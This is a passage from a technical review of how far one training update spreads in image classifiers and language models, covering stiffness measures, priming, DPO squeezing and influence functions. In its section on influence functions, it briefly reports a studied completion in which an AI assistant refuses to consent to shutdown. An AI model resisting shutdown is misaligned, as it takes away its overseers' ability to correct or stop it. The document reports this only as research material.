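If the step is small enough, the loss on the first image always falls. The loss on the second falls if $g_1\cdot g_2$ is positive, and rises if it is negative. Observing the change in loss is therefore equivalent, to first order, to checking whether the gradients are aligned, and researchers can measure stiffness without taking the step. Fort and colleagues use two versions, each averaged over many pairs:

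$$S_{\text{sign}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{sign}(g_1\cdot g_2)\big], \qquad S_{\cos} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{g_1\cdot g_2}{\|g_1\|\,\|g_2\|}\right]$$

Sign stiffness is the share of pairs in which the step helps minus the share in which it harms. For example, a value of 0.4 could mean the step helps in 70% of pairs and harms in 30%. Cosine stiffness also reflects how closely the gradients align. Neither version depends on the length of the gradients, so neither shows how large the effect is. A stiffness of zero may mean that a step has no effect on other images, or that it helps half of them and harms the other half.

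Fort and colleagues trained small networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and the CIFAR collections, froze them at several stages and compared the gradients of a few hundred to a few thousand images.

**Class and training stage.** At the start of training, a step on one image helped only other images of the same class, perhaps through crude shared features such as overall brightness. Stiffness between classes then rose, so a step on one class increasingly helped others. Better edge detectors, for instance, are useful for almost any picture. Once the networks began to overfit, with the loss rising on new images while still falling on the training images, stiffness fell towards zero both between and within classes.

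The 100 classes in CIFAR-100 fall into 20 groups, such as flowers. A network trained only on the 100 class labels had higher stiffness between classes in the same group than between classes in general. Stiffness was also higher among classes of living things and among classes of non-living things.

**Distance and learning rate.** Within a class, stiffness fell as images became less similar in their pixels. The distance at which a line fitted to this decline reached zero, which the paper calls the "dynamical critical length", shrank during training. It was also shorter in networks trained with a higher learning rate, even when their training loss was the same. The gradients describe an infinitesimal step from frozen weights, so the larger steps do not directly explain this difference. The higher learning rate must have led to a different network, in which an update on one image helps others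 over a shorter distance.

The rise in stiffness between classes is evidence of diffuse learning in the middle of training. The later fall is harder to interpret because stiffness near zero is also compatible with widespread interference.

### Effects within and between classes

The original relative-change measure assumes a single output. Dan, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamics of Local Elasticity During Training of Neural Nets*, found that its obvious extension to several classes did not separate effects within a class from effects between classes. They replaced it with

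$$S(x,x') = \frac{\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{t+1}(x'),\,p_t(x')\big)}{\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{t+1}(x),\,p_t(x)\big)}$$

where $p_t(x)$ is the set of class probabilities the network gives to $x$, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. They averaged this ratio over all pairs formed from 20 images of one class and 20 of another.

Networks with 18 layers were trained on three classes at a time from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). On all three datasets, an update on one image affected images of the same class more than images of other classes. This difference appeared long before the networks reached their final accuracy. The within-class ratio then stayed roughly constant, while the between-class ratio fell.

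That fall is compatible with the rise in stiffness between classes. As training progresses, a step can change the outputs for other classes less, while the changes it does make help more consistently.

Two choices in the experiment probably exaggerate the separation. Dan and colleagues picked the three classes that the network classified most accurately, which for CIFAR-100 were motorcycles, oranges and wardrobes. Updates may separate less cleanly between similar classes, such as cats and dogs. The new measure also grows with the square of a small change, which explains part of the sharper contrast. If a step shifts the log-probabilities on another image by a tenth as much as on the training image, the new measure is about a hundredth as large for that image.

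Dan and colleagues found the opposite trend in regression, where the output is a number instead of a class. Updates became more diffuse as the network learned. The researchers trained a five-layer network to add up the absolute values of 50 random numbers, and used the original measure. Relative change fell with distance at every stage they examined, but it rose quickly in an early "elastic" phase, while the error was dropping fast, and stayed high in a later "inelastic" phase.

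Local learning is unlikely on this task. Two such inputs are typically about 10 apart, with a standard deviation of about 1, so the data contain no clusters. The same simple rule also applies to every input. The result shows that updates can become more diffuse during training, but not that they do so on photographs.

### Larger models and newer measurements

Comparing the gradients of every pair of images is computationally demanding because it requires a full gradient for each image. *Gradient-Weight Alignment as a Train-Time Proxy for Generalization in Classification Tasks* (2025) identifies this as a barrier to large studies and also finds that the average alignment between pairs is noisy early in training.

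Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025), in *The Loss Kernel*, perturb a trained network's weights instead of comparing gradients. They make many small random changes that keep the overall training loss low, and record which images' losses rise and fall together. If the changes were tiny and equally likely in every direction, the correlation between two images' losses would equal the images' cosine stiffness. Keeping the loss low rules out some directions, so the method only approximates the effect of a training step.

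They applied it to Inception-v1, a convolutional network, using 10,000 ImageNet pictures. Correlations were strong within classes and followed the hierarchy of concepts in WordNet, a dictionary. The broadest groups were animals and objects, and narrower groups such as dogs and birds appeared within them. But the groups did not always match the labels. For example, a fluffy coat was strongly correlated with fluffy animals, and round objects with other round objects. A network with random weights had no such structure, and during training the broad groups appeared before the narrow ones.

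This is some of the better evidence for Vaintrob's picture of clusters at several levels of granularity. It also suggests that a test based only on class labels will miss some clusters. But it does not show that learning within a cluster resembles linear regression.

Studies of the tangent kernel and of influence support the same general pattern:

- *GradPCA* (2025) displays the tangent kernels of three classifiers trained on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and finds blocks that correspond to classes. The networks had trained for 400 passes through the data, so this structure can survive long training.
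- *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) estimates which training images most affect a prediction. For a handwritten 0 they were mostly other 0s and occasionally 6s. A list of the strongest influences does not reveal how much thousands of weaker ones contribute together.

Influence estimates can also make an image look unimportant only because the network fits it well. *Influence Is the Target-Response Jacobian Times Residuals* (2026) tests this on a small MNIST classifier that gave its training images a median probability of about 0.92 for the correct class. The standard estimates predicted that slightly changing a training label would have almost no effect on test images. Without the factor for the remaining error, the predictions explained 92% of the variation in the actual effects.

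An update on an unusual image may reach further than the image's lack of close neighbours suggests. *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution* (2026) examines the stage of training at which the loss curvature in the sharpest direction is so high that steps begin to overshoot. For 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, it compares each image's distance from its class average with how far its gradient points along that direction. The correlation was −0.11 before this stage and 0.39 during it. During this stage, then, the gradients of more unusual images tended to point further along the sharpest direction, where moving the weights strongly affects the overall loss. However, the experiment measured gradient directions, not the resulting changes on other images.

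### A class can contain thousands of images

An update that stays within one class can still affect far more than Vaintrob's "small number of datapoints", since each class in CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training pictures. In *Neural Collapse*, Kothapalli (2022) reviews evidence that, when training continues after a classifier has fitted all its training labels, the final hidden activations for each class shrink towards a single point. If two pictures have identical activations there, any change to the last layer's weights changes their outputs identically. Training on one truck picture would then, through that layer, change the outputs for every training picture of a truck equally, though earlier layers may still be more selective.

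Small effects on other classes can also add up. Suppose a step on a CIFAR-10 picture has an average relative effect of 0.5 on the 5,000 pictures in its class and 0.05 on the other 45,000. The effects sum to 2,500 within the class and 2,250 outside it, so almost half the total falls on other classes, even though the average effect is ten times larger within the class. He and Su, Fort and colleagues, and Dan and colleagues report averages for pairs of images or classes, which do not include this share or the number of images that change noticeably.

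Attempts to correct single mistakes show why both numbers matter. In *Learning Where to Edit Vision Transformers*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained an ImageNet classifier for up to 100 steps on one picture it had misclassified, such as a volleyball it had labelled a basketball. Most methods corrected the chosen picture nearly every time, but it was much harder to correct similar mistakes as well without changing the predictions for unrelated pictures. Editing fewer weights protected the unrelated pictures but corrected fewer of the similar ones. Editing the attention layers, which combine information from different parts of the picture, changed more predictions for unrelated pictures than editing certain feedforward layers did.

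Yang and colleagues checked for damage on 2,071 pictures about which the original network was nearly undecided. Most ordinary ImageNet test pictures are so easy that the predicted class would stay the same even if an edit changed the probabilities. A developer who checks only ordinary test accuracy after an edit could therefore miss much of its effect on other pictures.

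## How far does one update reach in a language model?

A training step on one passage usually helps a language model most with passages on similar subjects, but it also slightly changes the model's predictions for much other text. If the passage contains a surprising word, a few steps on it can make the model use that word where it makes no sense.

### One step on one passage

The most direct test, in *Hybrid Momentum Methods for Optimizing Deep Learning Models*, uses the 124-million-weight version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. The researchers took 2,000 passages of 256 tokens from the training data. For each passage, they restored the model to the same checkpoint, trained it for one step on that passage alone, and recorded the change in loss on 20 sets of other texts. Every step had the same length and used neither momentum nor Adam's rescaling, so the whole change came from one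 passage. They ran the test at three points in training, which gave 120,000 measurements.

In ten of the sets, the passages were on related subjects. The researchers found these passages with E5, a separate model that turns texts into lists of numbers (embeddings), giving similar numbers to texts with similar meanings. The other ten sets were random mixtures. E5 also scored how similar each training passage was to 32 passages from a set, and the researchers measured the loss on 32 different passages from the same set. The similarity scores therefore didn't depend on GPT-2's updates, which avoids the circularity described in the first section.

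This experiment measures which training passages help a given set of texts, whereas the reach of an update is about which texts a given training passage helps. For small steps the two are closely related, because both depend on the inner product of the two loss gradients, which is the same whichever gradient comes first.

Training on a passage generally lowered the loss on a related set more when the passage was more similar to that set, and this gain rose sharply among the most similar passages. Shared words and word pairs explained only part of this link. To measure how concentrated the gains were, the researchers subtracted the average gain on the other 19 sets from each gain, set negative results to zero, and added up the results. The table shows the share of this total that came from the 20% of passages most similar to the set. If similarity made no difference, the share would be about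 20%.

| Training steps completed | Share of set-specific gains from the most similar 20% | Average fall in loss on random mixtures |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 31.9% | 0.93 millionths |
| 50,000 | 33.4% | 2.25 millionths |
| 100,000 | 33.3% | 1.40 millionths |

On average, each of the most similar passages contributed about twice as much as each of the others, but the others together contributed two-thirds of the total.

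The subtraction makes learning look more local than it is. It removes whatever the sets have in common, so a step that lowers the loss equally on all 20 sets scores zero. There was some shared benefit, since the last column of the table shows that the average step slightly improved predictions even on random mixtures. Replacing negative results with zero makes the gains look more spread out, because random variation gives many dissimilar passages a small positive result.

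The researchers also report a much higher figure. At 100,000 steps, the most similar 20% of passages accounted for 92% of the net fall in loss on the related sets. The less similar passages also affected the loss, but their gains and losses largely cancelled out. The loss fell in only 52.67% of the pairings of a passage with a set.

For example, suppose the most similar passages produce gains of 12 and losses of 2.8, while the rest produce gains of 25 and losses of 24.2. The most similar passages then account for 9.2 of the net total of 10, or 92%, but for only 12 of the 37 units of gain, or 32%. If losses exceeded gains in the remaining passages, the net share could exceed 100%.

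A typical step on GPT-2 therefore affects many texts but helps only slightly more of them than it harms. A figure of 52.67% corresponds to about 0.05 on the sign version of stiffness, which runs from −1 to 1.

GPT-2 is small by current standards, and people rarely train language models with the plain gradient steps used here. Adam's rescaling could make the effects more diffuse, for the reasons given earlier.

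### How long the effect lasts

The experiment mentioned in the first section, in which one of two copies of a model took a step on a chosen batch, also used GPT-2. The batch contained 491,520 tokens, and the researchers removed all overlapping text from the rest of the training data. After 5,000 more steps, the loss on that batch was still 0.030 lower in the copy that had trained on it, so that copy gave the correct tokens about 3% more probability (as a geometric average).

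That result is for Muon, a recent optimiser that retains past gradients only briefly. After 2,500 steps, its coefficient on an old gradient is about $10^{-56}$, so the lasting effect must come from the change that the step made to the weights and to the later course of training, not from the retained gradient. With a variant of Muon designed to retain old gradients, the difference was 0.016.

The researchers measured this difference only on the batch itself. The test shows that one update can have a lasting effect, but not how many other texts it affects.

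### Priming

Training on a new fact can make a model repeat a word from it in contexts where the word does not belong. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) call this priming in *How New Data Permeates LLM Knowledge and How to Dilute It*. They used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to write 1,320 short texts, 110 for each of 12 keywords. The keywords were colours, places, jobs and foods, and the texts ranged from true statements to words in random order.

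One text, about hurricanes, ends with the claim that people most often associate joy with the colour vermilion. After training on it, a model also used "vermilion" for the colour of sand, polluted water and human skin.

Let $k$ be the keyword, $c$ the text that comes before it in training, and $t$ an opening on the same theme, such as the start of a sentence about the colour of sand. The two scores are

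$$S_{\text{mem}}=\frac{P_{\text{after}}(k\mid c)}{P_{\text{before}}(k\mid c)},\qquad S_{\text{prime}}=\mathbb{E}_t\!\left[\frac{P_{\text{after}}(k\mid t)}{P_{\text{before}}(k\mid t)}\right]$$

The memorisation score measures how much more likely the keyword becomes in its original context, and the priming score does the same for the other openings. Because both are ratios, a high score does not always mean a visible change. A score of 100 could reflect a rise from 1% to 100%, or from one in ten million to one in 100,000. But when Sun and colleagues sampled responses from the model, the keywords did appear more often.

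Each text appeared in 20 to 40 consecutive batches of eight examples, so these experiments measure short training runs rather than single updates. But when a text was shown only once every 20 batches, three exposures were enough for the main priming pattern to appear.

Sun and colleagues took eight measurements before training, and the best predictor of priming was how surprising the keyword was, measured by the probability the model gave it in its original context. Texts caused very little priming unless this probability was below about 0.001. The result held for PaLM-2, Gemma and Llama models, and also among texts with the same keyword. Those texts share the same starting probabilities in the priming score, so the rarity of the word itself can't explain the differences between them.

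The size of the first step does not explain this threshold either. For a keyword with probability $p$, the loss derivative with respect to that keyword's score is $p-1$, which is −0.9 when $p$ is 0.1 and −0.99999 when $p$ is 0.00001. If the kernel is the same, the first step is almost equally large in both cases. Over many steps, however, the less likely keyword's score has much further to rise, and a larger total change could spread further. Sun and colleagues tested this idea by checking whether priming and memorisation grew together during the first five steps. The two grew together in PaLM-2 but not in Llama or Gemma, so the mechanism remains unknown.

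Priming was much weaker across themes, though it did not disappear. A text about vermilion mostly affected prompts about colours, and had much less effect on prompts about countries or jobs. The learning is therefore fairly local by theme, but a developer who wants to teach a model one fact about one colour could still affect a very large group of prompts that call for a colour.

Sun and colleagues found two ways to reduce priming by about 50–95% while the model still learned the new text:

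- **Introduce the surprise gradually.** They rewrote texts so that related words prepared the way for the keyword. For example, a rewritten claim about vermilion bananas first described the fruit as bright red-orange. For the 48 texts that had caused the most priming, this reduced the score by a median of 75% in PaLM-2 and 50% in Gemma and Llama. Some of the fall may simply reflect the choice of extreme cases, but ordinary rewrites reduced priming less.
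- **Discard the largest weight changes.** After training, they cancelled the largest 8% of the changes to the weights and kept the rest. In PaLM-2 this reduced priming by a median of 96% and left memorisation largely intact. The model's predictions on Wikipedia text did not get worse.

The second method is surprising because researchers often do the reverse, keeping only the largest changes to save space. When Sun and colleagues kept only the largest 15%, the model retained both the new text and the priming. The largest changes were therefore enough to store the text, but the smaller ones could also store it, with much less effect on other prompts. The effect of a single training run can thus be more or less local depending on which weight changes are kept.

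### From single tokens to whole responses

A step on a text combines the effects of many separate predictions, one for each token. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, extend the one-step formula for classifiers to this case. Let $\chi$ be a training prompt together with its response, and $\chi'$ another prompt and response. If the training response has $L$ tokens, the log-probabilities at position $m$ of the other response change by about

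$$\Delta\log\pi_m(\chi')\approx-\eta\sum_{l=1}^{L}A_m(\chi')\,K_{ml}(\chi',\chi)\,G_l(\chi)$$

As in the classifier version, $G_l$ is the predicted probabilities minus the correct answer, and $A_m$ corrects for the probabilities summing to one. The tangent kernel $K_{ml}$ now relates the scores at two positions in the texts.

The sum explains why a single word can dominate a step on a long text. If the kernels are similar, a keyword that the model predicts with 0.1% probability has about 100 times as much effect as a token it predicts with 99% probability. A long text with many poorly predicted tokens can also affect many contexts in total, even if each token affects only a few.

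Training on one response also raises the probability of similar responses to the same prompt, because the kernel depends on the responses as well as the prompts. Ren and Sutherland suggest this may explain some hallucinations after fine-tuning, in which a model answers one question with phrases or facts from the answer to another. Priming looks like an example of this, although Sun and colleagues did not test the formula.

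To add up effects over a whole training run, Ren and Sutherland assume that one example's relative influence on the others stays fairly stable, as it did for handwritten digits. They checked this assumption for language models too. The full calculation still takes a lot of compute. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) uses the formula to study how training on one prompt affects another, aiming to stop models from refusing harmless requests. It considers only the first token of each response to keep the calculation manageable.

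Some training methods also make particular responses less likely. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), for instance, trains a model on pairs of responses to raise the probability of the preferred one relative to the rejected one. Ren and Sutherland show that lowering the probability of one response can also lower the probability of nearly every other response, which they call the "squeezing effect".

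Suppose four responses have probabilities of 70%, 20%, 9% and 1%, and a training step with a learning rate of 1 changes their scores directly to make the last one less likely. The last response falls to 0.2%, but the second and third also fall, to 13.9% and 5.6%, and the first rises by about ten percentage points, to 80.3%.

In Ren and Sutherland's experiments with DPO, all the responses they tracked became less likely, including the preferred ones. They suggest that the probability moves to whatever output was already most likely, which could explain why some models begin to repeat phrases after this training. This shift is strongest when the rejected response was already unlikely, which is common when people or other models wrote the training responses.

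### Growing side effects in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the effect of an update on other problems can grow as training continues. Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, trained models of 1.5 to 7 billion weights on about 40,000 mathematics problems, rewarding each correct answer. Before training, they collected four of the model's solutions to each problem. During training, they recorded how updates changed the probabilities of these solutions for problems outside the current batch.

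The changes grew as training progressed, and the probabilities of correct solutions fell further. Average accuracy on four sets of test problems still improved. But after about 300 steps, the share of problems the models solved at least once in 256 attempts fell below the original model's. Pairs of checkpoints with larger falls in the probability of correct solutions also tended to have larger falls in the share of problems solved in 128 attempts.

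The probability of one correct solution can fall without harm, because the model may have become more likely to produce another correct solution to the same problem. The fall in the share of problems solved is stronger evidence of harm. The training and test problems were all mathematical, so these results show effects across one broad subject but not across unrelated ones.

Dan and colleagues found the opposite trend in image classifiers, where an update's effects on other classes shrank during training. One likely reason is that mathematics problems require overlapping skills and styles of solution, while images of different classes need different labels. Nguyen and colleagues argue that training mostly strengthens strategies that already work on easy problems, and that the model then applies them to problems where they work less well.

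### Similar in meaning, form or wording?

In the GPT-2 experiment, similarity of meaning helped predict where an update had an effect, but it seems to be a poor guide for pairs of short texts. In *GradientSpace*, Sridharan, Ravikumar and colleagues (2025) took 500 pairs of sentences that people had rated for similarity of meaning. They compared the sentences' embeddings, and also the gradients that the sentences produced in Llama-2-7B, a language model with seven billion weights. To save computation, they used only the gradients of LoRA adapters, which are small sets of trainable weights added to a frozen model. The similarity of two sentences' embeddings was poorly correlated with the similarity of their gradients.

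This may be compatible with the GPT-2 result. That result came from comparing passages of 256 tokens with sets of 32 passages, which would have averaged out many of the accidental features of individual texts. The clearest gains also came from the most similar passages, and a weak relationship among the others could easily produce a low correlation over all pairs.

In GPT-2, too, similarity between gradients predicted the effects better than similarity in meaning did. The researchers compared each training passage's gradient with the gradient of the 32 passages that represented a set. This similarity had a correlation of between 0.35 and 0.41 with the set-specific gain at the three checkpoints, higher than the correlation for embeddings. By the first-order formula, the gradient of the passages on which the loss was measured would predict the gain almost perfectly, before the other sets were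 subtracted. The correlation of only about 0.4 suggests that even passages on the same subject are imperfect substitutes for one another.

Grouping training data by gradient can also be useful. Sridharan and colleagues grouped a mix of finance questions, children's stories, computer code and mathematics this way. The groups cut across the four subjects. One combined programming terms such as "function" and "return" with words such as "price" and "calculate". Training a separate adapter for each group gave Llama-2-7B an average accuracy of 59.1%, compared with 53.3% when the examples were grouped by embedding and 38.3% when they were grouped at random. The gradient and embedding methods used different numbers of groups, so the gain over embeddings may not come entirely from the gradients.

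The gradients may be similar because the answers share a form rather than content. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* by rewriting the questions of five benchmarks, on general knowledge, reading, arithmetic, science and computer code, in seven answer formats. Each format required judging a statement true or false, choosing one of four options, or writing an answer in JSON, a standard data format.

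They then measured how closely the gradients aligned, correcting for noise in individual examples. The corrected alignment was about 0.4 between datasets that shared a kind of format but came from different benchmarks, and about zero between datasets that used the same benchmark but different kinds of format. This held for models of 1 to 13 billion weights from several families, and from the earliest checkpoints to the fully trained models. By this measure, a step on a multiple-choice arithmetic question has more in common with a step on a multiple-choice science question than with a step on an arithmetic question in JSON.

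The setup probably favours the form of an answer over its content. Kim and colleagues used only the gradient on the answer, which in a multiple-choice question can be a single letter. Much of what a model learns from an update on the letter "B" may be to reply with a letter. A full-sentence answer would contain more information about the subject.

Their averages also cover every pairing of an example from one dataset with an example from another. Each dataset has 64 examples, so at most one pairing in 64 involves the same question in two formats. Training on a question could therefore help a lot with a reworded version of it while hardly changing the average.

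Even with these limits, the result matters to developers who use gradients to choose training data. Kim and colleagues examined the selections that one such method, LESS, made for three benchmarks. For a multiple-choice benchmark, single-letter answers were 3.7 times as common in the examples LESS chose as in the available data. Such a selection can still improve scores, since the test requires answers in the right format, but it doesn't show that the examples teach the relevant knowledge.

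Shared wording may also contribute to priming. The training text about joy ends with a phrase about "the color", and many of the test prompts begin with the same words. Sun and colleagues did not separate this effect from that of the shared theme.

In *Empirical influence functions to understand the logic of fine-tuning*, Matelsky, Ungar and Kording (2024) also found that wording mattered more than meaning. They trained Phi-3, a language model with 3.8 billion weights, on one short text at a time and measured the change in loss on other statements. They used invented words, as in "a klarbu is a pimjon", so that the facts would be new to the model. They had expected each statement to have its greatest effect on statements with similar meanings and little effect on most others.

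Both expectations often failed. Almost every statement affected almost every other in its set, and the choice of invented words made a large difference even though it was irrelevant to the logic. After training on the facts that a klarbu is a pimjon and that all pimjons have a greev, the model was hardly more likely to state that a klarbu has a greev. The probability of the opposite statement barely changed either.

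Phi-3 did much better when Matelsky and colleagues put the same facts in the prompt instead of training on them. In the priming experiments, surprising keywords also had a much less distinctive effect when the text was in the prompt. A model may therefore be able to infer which statements a new fact affects, even though a gradient step on that fact does not change its answers to match.

Matelsky and colleagues interpret their results as evidence that training has dense effects, changing relevant and irrelevant statements alike. Their evidence for unrelated text is weak. The statements in each set shared most of their wording, such as "belongs to the set of", so a step that made those words more likely would have lowered the loss on nearly every statement. The set about membership contained one unrelated sentence, about frogs and toads hibernating, and its loss changed only slightly. Testing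 many more unrelated sentences, with different wording and subjects, would show whether the effects extend beyond the shared phrases.

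## Does an answer depend on a few training documents or on many?

Most language-model answers that researchers have traced depend on a great many training documents. The main difference between facts and calculations is that each factual question has mostly its own set of influential documents, while questions that need the same calculation share many of theirs. The evidence comes from training data attribution, which estimates how much each training document contributed to a given output. These estimates are rough, especially for facts.

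### How influence functions work

Influence functions, a widely used attribution method, estimate how an answer would change if the training data contained one more or one fewer copy of a document $z$. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) derives the estimate in three steps, starting from the weights $\theta^\star$ that minimise the average loss on $N$ documents.

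1. Add the loss on $z$ to the training objective, multiplied by a small number $\varepsilon$. Setting $\varepsilon$ to $1/N$ amounts to adding one copy of the document, and $-1/N$ to removing one.

$$\theta^\star(\varepsilon)=\arg\min_\theta\;\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N L(z_i,\theta)+\varepsilon L(z,\theta)$$

2. Track the minimum as $\varepsilon$ changes. The gradient of the whole objective is zero at the minimum, whatever the value of $\varepsilon$. Differentiating this condition at $\varepsilon=0$ shows how the best weights move. Here $H$ is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes the loss curvature in every direction.

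$$\frac{d\theta^\star}{d\varepsilon}=-H^{-1}\nabla_\theta L(z,\theta^\star)$$

3. Multiply by the gradient of the output $f$, which is usually the log-probability of the answer.

$$\frac{df}{d\varepsilon}=-\nabla_\theta f(\theta^\star)^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla_\theta L(z,\theta^\star)$$

Without $H^{-1}$, the last formula would give the first-order effect of one gradient step on $z$ with learning rate $\varepsilon$. The inverse Hessian accounts for the other documents, whose gradients oppose weight changes that would raise the loss on them.

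Real networks don't meet the conditions for this derivation, because they have no unique minimum and developers usually stop training before reaching any minimum. Grosse and colleagues therefore use a modified version that starts from the finished model and lowers the loss on $z$ while penalising changes to the weights and to the outputs on the training data. The score describes a small adjustment near the finished model, so Grosse and colleagues expect it to miss changes that reorganise the network, such as the formation of complex circuits. Some of the most diffuse learning may involve such reorganisation.

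### How influence differs from the effect of one update

Influence scores can make learning look more local than single updates do, because the inverse Hessian reduces the contribution of whatever a document shares with most of the training data. For example, the two-weight linear model from the first section might have 99% of its training inputs at (1, 0) and 1% at (0, 1). A gradient step on a new example at (1, 1) moves both weights equally, so each weight accounts for half of the change in output there. The influence calculation divides the first weight's movement by 0.99 and the second's by 0.01. The first weight then accounts for only 1% of the calculated change, because nearly all the other training data constrain it.

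An influence score also differs from the effect of an update because it uses the gradients of the finished model, while the update acted on the network as it was at that moment. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues, 2026) estimates how far each example's update moved a model towards its final weights. In the Pythia language models, literary texts were more strongly aligned with that direction early in training, and scientific and technical texts were more strongly aligned later. The measure concerns distance between weights rather than changes in answers, but the results show why a score from the finished model can't represent the whole history of training.

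An influence ranking covers only one answer, so a short list of influential documents is not evidence of local learning. The same few documents could rank highest for every answer, and researchers have to compare the rankings for different questions to find out whether they do.

### Many documents with very unequal shares

Grosse and colleagues ran the first large study of this kind, on four language models with 810 million to 52 billion weights, whereas the largest network in earlier influence studies had 300 million. They used an approximation of the Hessian called EK-FAC and considered only the feedforward layers. They estimated how much 512-token passages from the pretraining data influenced a range of completions, including statements of fact, computer code and role-play.

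The highest influence scores usually followed a power law: each time a score threshold doubles, the number of passages above it falls by the same factor. In the 22-billion-weight model, the top 1% of passages accounted for between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the completion.

Even so, one of their scans covered five million passages, and 1% of that is 50,000. No single passage dominated either. A score of 1 means that adding another copy of the passage would multiply the probability of the whole completion by about 2.7. Scores above 0.1 were rare, and no passage scored above 1 for any of the eight completions whose scores the researchers plotted. The completions contained far more information than one such passage could supply, so the models must have learned them from the combined effect of many passages.

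The 12–52% range leaves out passages with negative influence. Grosse and colleagues suspect that this makes influence look less concentrated than it is, much as setting losses to zero made the gains in the GPT-2 experiment look more spread out.

The most influential passages for larger models shared less wording with the completion. In one completion, an AI assistant refuses to consent to being shut down. For the 810-million-weight model, all 20 of the most influential passages shared short strings of words with this reply but had little or nothing to do with its subject. One was about an Israeli coalition government that had "no right to continue existing". For the 52-billion-weight model, the top passages included a scene in which a spaceship's computer is sorry that its crew must leave, and a story about a man close to dying of thirst in a desert.

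Learning therefore seems to become more diffuse as models grow, at least when judged by wording. But a passage still had significant influence only when phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the completion, and its influence fell almost to zero when the order was reversed.

### Facts and calculations

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) used the same method to compare factual questions with simple mathematics. They studied two models from the company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion weights. Ranking the full pretraining data for even one question would take about as much computation as pretraining, so they ranked a sample of five million documents, each 512 tokens long.

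Each model received 40 factual questions, such as the name and height of the tallest mountain, and answered half of them correctly. It also received 40 reasoning questions of two types, both of which it could solve at least 80% of the time. For the first type, both models calculated the slope of a line through two points. For the second type, the smaller model did two-step arithmetic, such as (7 − 4) × 7, and the larger one solved linear equations. The researchers calculated influence on the whole response, including the working, and divided it by the response's information content so that they could compare long and short responses.

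| Result | Factual questions | Reasoning questions |
|---|---|---|
| Answer appears in the top 0.01% of documents, 7B model | 55% | 7.4% |
| Answer appears in the top 0.01% of documents, 35B model | 30% | 0% |
| Influence of each document, relative to the information in the response | Usually higher, varies more between questions | Usually lower, varies less |
| Same documents influence different questions | Mostly no | Yes, for questions of the same type in three of four cases |
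| Share of positive influence held by the top documents, 35B model | Slightly lower | Slightly higher |

The first two rows are weaker evidence than they look, because the low figures for reasoning may partly reflect a shortage of answers to the reasoning questions in the sample. The researchers searched the top 0.01%, which is 500 documents, with the help of another language model and checked the matches by hand. They also searched part of the remaining sample to see whether it contained answers to the reasoning questions. There they found the answer to at least one step for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, but a complete answer for only one question. For slopes and linear equations, they found answers to only three steps.

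For every pair of questions, Ruis and colleagues correlated the influence scores of all five million documents. Documents that helped with one slope question tended to help with others, whereas most pairs of factual questions showed no such relationship. The p-values for the reasoning questions, all below $4\times10^{-8}$, add little evidence, because with five million documents even a correlation of 0.0025 would produce one that small. Control questions that looked like the reasoning questions but required no reasoning are a better check, and most of them showed no correlation.

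Some individual documents mattered for many questions. For the 35-billion-weight model, eight documents that explained how to calculate a slope, in code or in equations, appeared 51 times in the top 100 lists for the 20 slope questions, an average of more than six lists each. One was a JavaScript function for finding the equation of a line. For the smaller model, 18 documents of this kind appeared 38 times.

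The last row of the table shows that, in the larger model, the top documents held a slightly smaller share of the total influence for factual questions than for reasoning questions. One might expect a larger share if facts depend on a few specific documents. Each document could still have more influence on a factual answer, because a document's share also depends on the scores of the others. For example, three documents with scores of 4, 3 and 3 all contribute more than three with scores of 1, 0.3 and 0.3, but the top document holds 40% of the total in the first case and 62.5% in the second. Ruis and colleagues suggest that a model may need to see a fact many times to memorise it, which would spread the influence over many documents. They also warn that the difference may be noise, since the top document for the reasoning question with the most concentrated influence was unrelated to it.

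### What this implies about local and diffuse learning

The overlap between rankings is the best evidence here for a contrast between local and diffuse learning. A document that influences one factual answer but few others has a local effect, at least among the questions tested. The effect is more diffuse when a JavaScript function helps a model find slopes for many different pairs of numbers, because the function improves answers to questions that don't look much like it.

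Still, the effect mostly stayed within one type of problem. Documents that helped with slopes did not generally help with arithmetic or linear equations. This effect is much narrower than Vaintrob's example of "understanding logic", and closer to the middle of his spectrum. Code was overrepresented among the influential documents for all the reasoning tasks, which may point to a more general effect, but it was also overrepresented among the documents that most harmed the answers.

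Part of the overlap may come from format. Kim and colleagues found that gradients can align because answers share a form, and Ruis and colleagues say that the formatting of the reasoning steps seems to explain some of the correlations they found. The control questions make it unlikely that format explains all of them.

The low influence of each document could also be an artefact of sampling. If reasoning depends on very rare documents, a sample of 2.5 billion tokens may have missed them. Ruis and colleagues think this is unlikely, because the top documents for reasoning questions were clearly relevant and because a model would hardly need rare documents to learn to subtract and multiply small numbers. Their argument is convincing for these tasks but gives little evidence about harder mathematics or other kinds of reasoning. The study also left out the fine-tuning data and treated the attention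 layers as fixed.

### How reliable are the estimates?

Critics object that influence scores are fragile and often track surface form. Different approximations of the same formula can disagree. In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) extended influence functions to a model with 70 billion weights and compared their method with an earlier one. For a question about cultural differences between Brazil and Mexico, their method ranked a conversation about Costa Rica first. The earlier method's top result was a discussion of whether near-death experiences show that souls exist.

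Retraining tests attribution scores more directly. Researchers train a model on many random subsets of the data and check whether the scores predict how an output varies from one subset to another. The correlation between the predicted and actual outputs is called the linear datamodeling score.

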